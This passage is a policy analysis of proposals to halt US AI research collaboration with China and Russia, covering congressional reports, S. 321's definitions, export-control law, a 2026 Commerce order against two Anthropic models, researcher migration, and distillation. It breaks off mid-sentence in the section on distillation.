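Some of these figures are less certain than they look. *Fox in the Henhouse* gives over 700 defence-linked papers and over 300 grants. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 papers, while an Associated Press story in The Republic, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, gives about 700 grants. The press release and the Associated Press story both put the money at more than $2.5 billion. The Associated Press gives that as the value of the grants, which probably also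 paid for a lot of work with no Chinese co-author.

The Energy Department count is even looser. Many authors acknowledge the department by citing the contract for an entire national laboratory, which can be worth billions of dollars and also covers maintenance and staff. The committee complains, fairly, that this hides what the government paid for. But it also means a paper may be counted because one author used a laboratory's equipment.

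"Defence-linked" is also a broad label. It covers every university that SASTIND helps supervise, so a pure mathematics paper written with a Tsinghua professor would count.

### What a joint paper proves

A joint paper is good evidence that its authors worked together and that the Chinese institution had the results, often before publication. Both sides probably gained some tacit knowledge. The paper doesn't show which side learned more, whether American money paid for the Chinese share of the work, or whether the PLA used the results.

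Sometimes it doesn't even show that research crossed a border. One of the committee's cases is a quantum physics paper by a Brown University team that included a postdoctoral researcher with a second affiliation in Shanghai.

The case study most relevant to AI is a 2025 paper on sequential decision-making by researchers at two American and two Chinese universities. One of the Chinese universities, Beihang, is a "Seven Sons" school that has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. The work was partly funded by a US Navy grant for planning the missions of autonomous swarms. The paper was about the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices when the outcomes are uncertain. The model is decades old and underlies reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. The committee is right that the military can use such models for drones and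 electronic warfare, but they also have civilian uses, such as deciding when a warehouse should reorder stock.

The strongest evidence of actual transfer comes from materials science. The committee obtained a document, which it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". If the document is genuine, Chinese officials believed that the partnership had benefited China militarily. The committee's reports contain no equally direct evidence of transfer in AI.

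Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael responded to the findings in December 2025 by ordering damage assessments of selected cases, according to LatestLY's *Pentagon Tightens Research Security After Probe Flags China-linked Collaborations*. His order suggests that counting papers had not measured the harm.

### Who learns more?

The committee accepts that open collaboration is the right policy for most fields. It objects to collaboration on dual-use and emerging technologies because it thinks the tacit knowledge gained during the work is valuable in itself. This is the best answer to the argument that restricting research is pointless when the results will appear in a journal anyway.

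The committee's main example in AI is the career of Song-Chun Zhu. *CCP on the Quad* calls him only "Researcher 2", but the House Select Committee on China named him in an earlier inquiry into his federal grants, which totaled at least $30 million. Zhu was a professor at UCLA from 2002 to 2020 and ran a laboratory there that worked on surveillance robots, among other things. In 2004, he founded an institute near Wuhan. In 2020, he moved to Beijing and set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed body that is trying to build AGI.

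BIGAI has hired more than 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities, many of them from Zhu's old group at UCLA. Some members of the group who stayed at UCLA still write papers with the institute, and the committee found at least seven recent papers by BIGAI researchers that had Pentagon funding. In March 2023, Zhu told a Chinese political advisory body that AGI would be an "ace in the hole" for the country that developed it first. He compared the effort to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

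Zhu's move to Beijing brought knowledge to a Chinese AGI programme, but it is weak evidence for a ban on joint research. Much of what he took was his own expertise, and a rule against co-authorship wouldn't have kept him in Los Angeles. It is also unclear how much the move helped China compete with the Western companies pursuing AGI, because BIGAI follows a different approach, which it calls "small data, big task".

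Supporters need to show that cooperation sends out more knowledge than it brings back. The committee says that "China wins twice", by gaining technology while controlling what leaves the country. It cites a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, in which 26% had been refused access to archives and nearly one in ten had been questioned by the authorities. China has also restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic publications.

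These complaints are fair, though access to archives matters more to historians than to AI researchers. American AI researchers do benefit quite a lot from Chinese work, as their use of Qwen shows. The committee's paper counts don't include an estimate of what Americans learned.

Energy Department executives gave the committee a different defence of having nearly 2,000 Chinese researchers in the national laboratories in 2025. According to the committee, the executives wanted the researchers to see how advanced the laboratories were and go home discouraged. The committee called this reasoning "stunningly naïve".

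### From tighter rules to a full halt

Senator Hawley's case for his bill also depends on a halt hurting China more than the United States. He treats China as dependent on American ingenuity, and his office's announcement quotes him warning that money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States".

China's larger gain from each joint project doesn't mean that a halt would hurt it more than the United States, because China now needs foreign collaborators less. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that Hawley's bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the dominance it is supposed to protect.

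The case against narrower measures is stronger. American researchers can work with a blacklisted Chinese university if the work counts as fundamental research. *Fox in the Henhouse* found that the Pentagon's 1286 list contained only a small fraction of China's known talent-recruitment programmes and defence laboratories. The Pentagon also didn't check on grants after awarding them, so a researcher could pass the initial screening and then take on a risky partner a year later. In October 2026, the House committee rejected the idea that universities can police themselves, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*.

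But Congress could fix all of these faults by writing better lists and enforcing them, which is roughly what the committee proposes. Its current bill would restrict federally funded work with institutions already on US government lists. The case for a full halt requires the strong reading of military-civil fusion, which holds that any laboratory can be made to share what it knows with the military, so research could still reach the military through any institution missing from the list.

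Supporters of a halt can cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) against the view that chip controls are enough. It warns that even successful controls on computing power for training may not stop China from building an advantage in AI, because open models need less computing power to deploy and Chinese factories generate large amounts of industrial data. But a ban on joint research wouldn't stop the factories from producing data either.

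### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Supporters also make a safety argument for staying ahead. Suppose an American company builds a powerful new system and wants six months to test it before release. If its closest Chinese rival is a year behind, the company can take the six months and still be first. If the rival is only three months behind, the company has to choose between finishing the tests and releasing first. A halt that lengthened the lead would therefore give the company more time to be careful.

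A related worry is who will develop AGI first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the June 2025 hearing that AI from authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism". Clark was asking for stronger controls on chips, though, not an end to joint research.

The argument works only if whoever is ahead uses the lead to work on safety. When Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Cutting ties with China would also leave companies with a reason to hurry, since an American laboratory's closest competitor may well be another American laboratory.

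Cutting ties could also speed up the race. The Cairo Review essay argues that if both governments believe the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, neither will calmly let the other get there first. The side that thinks it is losing might attack the other's data centres, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. The essay quotes a 2017 warning from Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and criticises him for since becoming a strong advocate of winning that race.

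The essay is mainly about chip controls, and losing co-authors is much less provocative than losing chips. But one of its points applies well to research. Each government acts on what it believes about the other's progress, and scientists who work together are one way to learn about that progress. Without them, both sides can more easily assume the worst.

Supporters can reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Zhu's 2023 speech is decent evidence that some influential people in China want to race, but it came five months after Washington's first sweeping chip controls, so it can't show what China would have done without American pressure.

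### The case regarding Russia

The case for cutting off Russia is based on the military use of research, not on the prospect of a Russian AGI programme. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that only the United States and China could build AI at scale. But a method that helps a drone find its target when its signal is jammed could be useful to Russian forces in Ukraine almost at once, even if it brought AGI no closer. The argument for a ban is therefore simpler than it is for China, because it doesn't depend on who leads in AI or by how much.

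Much of the concern about Russia is about China's support for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report accused China of exporting dual-use goods that power Russia's military, and noted that NATO had called China a "decisive enabler" of the war. The commission's 2026 report found that China supplies 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes, under a chapter on China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, a single US agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

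Supporters could infer that research shared with China may also end up in Russian weapons. That is plausible, but the 90% figure covers only imports, so it doesn't show how much scientific knowledge reaches Russia through China. If a lot does, a ban on working with Russians would leave the main route open. American scientists already do little joint AI research with Russia, so such a ban would disrupt little research, but it would also keep very little from the Russian army.

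## Can the law say which research is covered?

The law has no definition of AGI-enabling research, and Senator Hawley's bill, S. 321, avoids the need for one by covering almost any work that involves a computer. Its definition of AI includes systems that learn from data, but also any "system, software, or process that uses computation" to "determine outcomes, make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations". Gupta and Reddie concluded in a critique on the legal site Lawfare that this covers all existing software. For instance, a spreadsheet that calculates exam grades would count because it determines outcomes.

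### Three projects under S. 321

Suppose an American professor works with colleagues at Tsinghua University on a paper about training large models and on a medical imaging study, and also teaches a statistics course there.

The paper compares settings for training large language models. Supporters of a halt want to stop this kind of work, and the bill covers it.

The imaging study tests software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. It has little to do with AGI, but the software aids a doctor's decision, so building it with Tsinghua would be an offence. The professor might avoid committing one by using someone else's program unchanged, because the bill bans research "of" AI and doesn't mention research that only uses AI. Adjusting the program to read the scans better would probably be an offence.

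An exemption for medicine would cause a different problem, because methods designed for medical research can later be used in other kinds of AI. In 2015, a team at the University of Freiburg designed a neural network called U-Net to outline cells and other structures in biomedical images. Versions of it later became a core part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

It is harder to tell whether the bill covers the statistics course. Ordinary teaching (the "instruction function") doesn't count as research, though supervising a doctoral student in a laboratory probably does. But the separate ban on transferring "information relating to research" has no exception for teaching, and the bill lists statistics among the techniques that can make a system AI. A lecture in Beijing on regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, could therefore violate this ban. Emailing the slides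 from California might also violate the trade ban, because slides are copyrighted and the U.S. Senate text of the bill covers intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI.

A prosecutor is unlikely to charge anyone over a lecture on regression, but the professor would have to guess which cases prosecutors would leave alone, and a wrong guess could cost the university its federal grants. The bill requires the Attorney General to write regulations enforcing the research ban, and these might settle some of the doubtful cases. But a later Attorney General could rewrite them, and they would be a weak legal basis for exceptions that Congress had left out.

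The trade ban causes similar problems for open-source software. Gupta and Reddie found code from Chinese organisations in PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. To obey the import ban, an American company would have to find out which parts of its software came from China, which companies still struggle to do. Gupta and Reddie also argue that an American who posted AI code publicly would be exporting it whenever a Chinese institution downloaded it.

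### Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers could use a narrower test instead. The table applies S. 321's definition and four alternatives to the same three projects.

| Test | Paper on training large models | Medical imaging study | Statistics course |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321's definition of AI | Yes | Yes, if the team develops the software | Not as research, but possibly under the transfer and trade bans |
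| Computing threshold | Only if the experiments are large enough | Usually not | No |
| List of techniques | If the method is on the list | If the software uses a listed method | Only if the list includes methods taught in the course |
| List of partners | Only if Tsinghua is on the list | Only if Tsinghua is on the list | Only if Tsinghua is on the list |
| Intended military use | Usually not | No | No |

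A computing threshold is the easiest of these to measure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have used published thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length and processor speed, and calls for something similar for AI models. A threshold would work less well for research, because scientists usually test a new training method on small models before anyone pays for a large run. The original transformer used a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a frontier model today. A threshold would also miss research on getting more out of fewer chips, which is probably what Chinese laboratories most want to learn.

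A list of techniques could name such research directly, but it would go out of date quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra time working through a problem before it answers. About four months later, DeepSeek released an open model that worked in a similar way. An agency would struggle to propose a rule, take comments and publish a final version in four months. A list can also be too broad, because techniques such as reinforcement learning have civilian as well as military uses.

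If the law listed prohibited partners, a university's compliance office would only have to look up a name, which is much easier than judging whether a paper brings AGI closer. But the list would stop a tumour study with a listed university and allow a paper on training methods with an unlisted start-up.

A test based on intended use works for research with an obvious military purpose, such as missile guidance, but it suits AGI badly because a general system has no single use and the people improving it may have none in mind. Lawmakers could instead ask whether the researchers intend to build AGI. That test would cover BIGAI, a Beijing institute that openly states this goal, but other laboratories could avoid it by describing their work differently.

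### How export rules treat knowledge

US export law has a different way of deciding which knowledge to restrict. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover dual-use goods, software and technology. A university lawyer would work through roughly these questions:

1. Do the rules apply to the information at all? "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something that the rules cover. Published information and the results of fundamental research are outside the rules.
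2. Does the Commerce Department control this technology? It keeps a list of controlled items and can also restrict particular users and uses.
3. Has anyone released the technology abroad, or to a foreign national in the United States?
4. Does the release need a licence, given the recipient's nationality and employer and what they plan to do with it?

If an employee of a Californian chip company tells a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa controlled, unpublished details of how to make an advanced chip, the law treats the conversation as a deemed export to China. Under the rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes, the export is to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A Chinese-born engineer who had since become a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian, and one with a green card would not count as foreign.

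An exchange counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which a computer runs.

The rules can also cover tacit knowledge. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, technology can pass to a foreign national through training or collaboration as well as through a file. In principle, then, the government wouldn't need a new law to restrict what American scientists teach their Chinese colleagues, but it has used export controls on AI almost entirely for chips (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

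The main attempt to go further was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put some model weights on the control list. Weights are easier to define than research because they are a file that someone either sends or doesn't. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement, while the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded. Even in force, the rule would not have stopped an American from explaining to a Chinese colleague how to train a similar model.

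### The exemption for fundamental research

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) set the policy on university research in 1985. Under the directive, the results of basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly should stay unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If the government needs to keep such research secret, it is supposed to classify it. The directive is still in force, and the export regulations follow the same principle.

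Under current export rules, the professor and the Tsinghua co-authors can discuss their training methods freely, as long as they intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions on publishing. They could lose this exemption if a company paid for the work and reserved the right to keep the results private. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology that someone brings into the project, such as a chipmaker's confidential designs.

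So the exemption depends on whether research is open, not on how important it is. Researchers can send a major advance in training to Beijing if they intend to publish it, but they may need a licence to send a minor trade secret about chipmaking. Supporters of the exemption argue that American science gains more from open exchange than it loses. Supporters of a halt answer that co-authors also share knowledge that never appears in the paper. Gupta and Reddie object that S. 321's trade ban would override decades of protection for fundamental research. The exceptions for published work and fundamental research are in the Commerce Department's regulations, not in the bill, so they would not automatically apply to the ban.

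The exemption has come under pressure mainly through conditions on federal funding. In January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the presidential memorandum NSPM-33 described the open research environment as under threat. The Biden administration then issued guidance requiring universities that receive federal money to set up research security programmes. The National Science Foundation has since restricted the awards that people and institutions linked to malign foreign talent programmes can receive. In early 2026, the Pentagon announced tighter security for fundamental research.

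Some proposals in Congress would go further. The House bill against funding fundamental research with certain foreign entities and its Senate counterpart, S. 2755, would cover institutions on the 1286 list and any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence. Congress dropped a separate amendment that would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any who went to work with a foreign entity of concern. Even a university that fully complies with the export rules can already lose federal money over work those rules don't restrict.

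### Could a ban cover published work?

The First Amendment would make it very hard for Congress to ban publication. Research papers are speech, and a law that stopped scientists from publishing would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research, is a precedent for secrecy. But following that precedent for AI would mean restricting a field in which much of the research is already public and anyone with a computer can contribute.

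Code and weights are less clearly protected as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

A ban on working together would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful methods. The government could argue that teaching a Chinese laboratory is similar assistance. But S. 321 covers every university in China, rather than a list of terrorist groups. A court might also find the phrase "information relating to research" too vague for a criminal offence.

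The main statutory protection is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". It would limit a president who tried to impose a halt through sanctions. It would do much less against S. 321's research ban, which would be a new criminal law that doesn't depend on emergency powers. The export control law has no equivalent protection. Its regulations exempt published information and software, but the Commerce Department could try to narrow that exemption, subject to the First Amendment.

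### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access by nationality to two AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 as a public version of Mythos 5, which is very good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence even for transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees unless they had green cards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company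 didn't comply.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, making it usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

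Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The company said it was complying with the order but considered it disproportionate.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second is a rule that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is a risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such notices, known as "is informed" letters, to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal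 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain the evidence for the order and to say whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). A review may not be necessary for an "is informed" letter, but his statement doesn't fully answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

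### Is using a model an export?

The order also treated online access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department found that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, design or code.

The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. A good counterexample in the Harvard Law Review essay is object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop an item for cyberattacks. But the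 order covered the models as a whole, without picking out dangerous answers.

The government's legal case was stronger regarding Anthropic employees who handled the weights directly, because the weights are the model itself. Rozenshtein warned that excluding these employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle much of the question. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of an item over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, argued that existing controls on physical exports don't apply to remote access. This suggests that many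 lawmakers doubted the department had the power that Lutnick used five months later.

The bill could also affect joint research. An American professor might need a licence to give a co-author in Beijing a login to a computer with controlled chips. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill had still passed only the House in late November. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that it was not among the three chip measures that lawmakers agreed to add to the defence bill in early December.

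### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson reported in The New York Times that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added filters to Fable 5 that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, some routine coding. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal".

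In the meantime, a customer of Anthropic had sued to cancel the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian programmers in Canada. In its complaint, filed in a federal court in Washington on June 23, it called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

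Legion dropped the case once it could use the models again, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether the order was legal. The government can sometimes avoid a ruling by lifting a control. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a Texas case about files for printing guns, the government argued that a constitutional challenge was moot because the agency no longer regulated the files.

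### Nationality as a dividing line

Nationality was a poor test for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic couldn't apply it without cutting off Americans. Better identity checks would have helped, but the order would still have excluded Legion's programmers and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. It also wouldn't have stopped an American citizen from passing the models' answers to a Chinese laboratory.

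Checking nationality is much easier inside a company, but excluding people does more harm there. Anthropic could have found out which employees were foreign, but it needed many of them to do its work. Lutnick seems to have recognised this, since he restored their access to Mythos 5 while most other restrictions remained.

A ban on joint research would avoid some of these difficulties. A paper has far fewer authors than Fable 5 had users, and authors usually know where their colleagues work. S. 321's research ban also depends mainly on a person's employer. It would therefore spare Chinese engineers at Anthropic, whom the June order shut out, but would probably stop an American from working with a German professor at Tsinghua.

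Everyone knew what the June order covered because Lutnick could name two finished models. A research ban would be less clear, since no official can name in advance the papers that will matter for AGI. The government has found it hard to be clear even about finished models. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covered. Thousands of scientists facing a criminal ban could not ask officials what a secret rule means, as a few large companies can.

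## Can expertise be stopped from moving?

Even a clear ban would bind only people under American jurisdiction, and much of what China learns from the United States doesn't require their consent. A law like S. 321 could stop a Stanford professor from running a project with Tsinghua, but it could do much less about a former student who returns to China or a company in Hangzhou that trains a model on an American model's answers.

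### People who go home

Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when the people who have it move, and many of those people in the United States grew up in China. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The institute's figure for 2019 was 27%.

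Most Chinese-origin AI researchers in the United States stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. In an older study, Georgetown's CSET found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

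The number of people who leave can understate how much expertise goes with them, though. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and wrote widely cited papers there with some of the field's best-known researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with the best open models. Five of the others became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train many more researchers.

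S. 321's research ban would not have covered Yang's training, because Carnegie Mellon isn't an entity of concern and a student on a visa isn't a "United States person". Once he founded Moonshot, the ban would have required his American former co-authors to stop working with him. Investigators could look for continued collaboration in travel records, consulting contracts and papers. It would be easiest to hide in papers, because an American who had helped could leave their name off. The number of joint papers would then fall faster than collaboration itself, and the government would lose its best measure of whether the ban was working.

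To stop experts from moving to China or Russia, the US government would have to prevent them from leaving the country, as it did with some Chinese scientists in the 1950s. Trade-secret law would not stop them, because it protects particular secrets and not the general skill an engineer picks up at work. California, home to most of the leading AI companies, refuses to enforce nearly all contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

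### Qian Xuesen

The most famous of them was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist. He came to the United States in 1935, studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

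A year later the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it but lost his security clearance, and he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation as a suspected Communist but also forbade him to leave, because of what he knew about rockets. For five years he taught at Caltech, largely confined to Los Angeles County, while officials waited for his knowledge to go out of date. They let him sail in September 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners.

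Qian became the leading figure in China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had wanted to keep him, called letting him go the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The five-year wait achieved little, because Qian's knowledge of 1950 designs mattered less than his judgement about how to set up a research programme and which approaches were worth trying, which goes out of date slowly. He also had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles, drawings and engineers in the late 1950s. China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one.

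Qian learned rocketry in America, as supporters of a halt can fairly point out, but the United States could probably have kept him. He had a chair at Caltech and had applied for citizenship before the government began treating him as a security risk.

Immigration regulations still allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if the departure would harm American interests. To use that power on AI researchers, the government would need to know what each of them knows, and it would have to fight in court with every engineer who could afford a lawyer. It would also give Chinese students a good reason to study elsewhere, such as in Canada.

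### Visa policy since 2025

A government can keep foreign researchers out more easily than it can stop researchers from leaving. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion from entering the United States. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to go much further and "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump backed away within weeks as part of a trade truce, and in August he said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

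In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for foreign engineers. The immigration service later said that the fee generally didn't apply to students who switch to a work visa inside the United States. Since early 2026 the government has also weighted the H-1B lottery towards better-paid jobs, which should favour AI engineers at large companies. So a Chinese doctoral graduate in the United States with an offer from Google can probably avoid the fee and should have better odds in the lottery, while a university hiring someone directly from Beijing now faces the $100,000 fee.

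It is too early to tell what these changes have done to the supply of AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers were all in the country by 2019, long before the new rules, and people with jobs and families are slow to move. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes them as still driving important work despite the crackdown on immigration. But RIETI, a Japanese research institute, cites a March 2025 survey by the journal Nature in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving. The survey covered all nationalities and fields, and many of those considering a move may not leave.

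The change in who comes to the United States is clearer, and it began before 2025. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the researchers in the Paulson Institute's NeurIPS sample in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang read this as a sign that more Chinese researchers are choosing never to leave China. Researchers who never come can't take anything home from an American laboratory, but the United States also loses the chance to persuade them to stay.

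### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The best data on such people come from DeepSeek, the company whose cheap model prompted Hawley's bill. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind its seven main papers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026). They found usable career records for 271 of them:

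- 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.
- 80 had held some affiliation in the United States, and most of these people are now in China.
- Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston's study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), found in its first round that 63% of the DeepSeek contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States.

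This 70% is much higher than the 10% that Sheehan and Zhuang found had gone back, but the two studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in the United States and looked at where they went. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, nearly all of whom were bound to be in China, so their figure can't be used as a rate of return for Chinese researchers in general. It is better evidence about what DeepSeek needed.

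The evidence on whether a halt would stop expertise from moving is mixed. More than half of the researchers with known careers had no recorded foreign affiliation for a halt to cut off. But the 80 with American experience were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. The median for the whole pool was 681, though a few very highly cited people can raise an average, so the real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Johnston and Zegart also report that researchers who spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain, but only 13 had spent five years or more there, too few to prove much.

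Tech Buzz China, a newsletter that maps researchers at Chinese laboratories, describes DeepSeek's core research team as entirely China-educated. Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. Both could be right, since someone with three degrees from Peking University who spent a year as a visiting researcher in Seattle is China-educated but also has an American affiliation.

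### Papers and open-weight models

Published papers are available to everyone at once. A doctoral student in Beijing or Moscow can read a new Google paper the day it appears, without contacting its authors. The same is true in the other direction. The median number of citations per DeepSeek researcher rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, and Johnston and Zegart attribute the rise partly to how quickly the field absorbed the company's 2025 papers.

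A ban on cooperation would stop American researchers from discussing a paper with colleagues in China and Russia, but those colleagues could still read it without violating the ban. No journal can show a result to Americans only, so the government would have to stop publication for everybody, which the First Amendment makes very hard. Companies can withhold their research voluntarily, and the leading ones already keep many of their methods to themselves.

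Open-weight models work similarly, except that the file contains the finished product. Meta can't recall the copies of Llama that people already have, so a halt could only affect future releases. S. 321's trade ban might affect them if posting a model online counts as exporting it. A download site could block Chinese internet addresses, but one person in Singapore could download the model and pass it on. Any sign of evasion would be in models built from that copy, which often keep the original's vocabulary file, layer sizes or characteristic mistakes.

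American companies would find an import ban harder to ignore than Chinese laboratories would find an export ban. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many US start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open models because they perform well and cost little. These companies have American bank accounts and customers who ask what is in their software. Chinese laboratories that use American models face neither constraint. A ban covering open models would therefore probably reduce American use of Chinese models more than Chinese use of American ones.

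### Distillation

To distil a model, a company writes a large number of prompts, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), collects the replies and trains its own model (the student) to produce them. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply made up of the word fragments, or tokens, y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce

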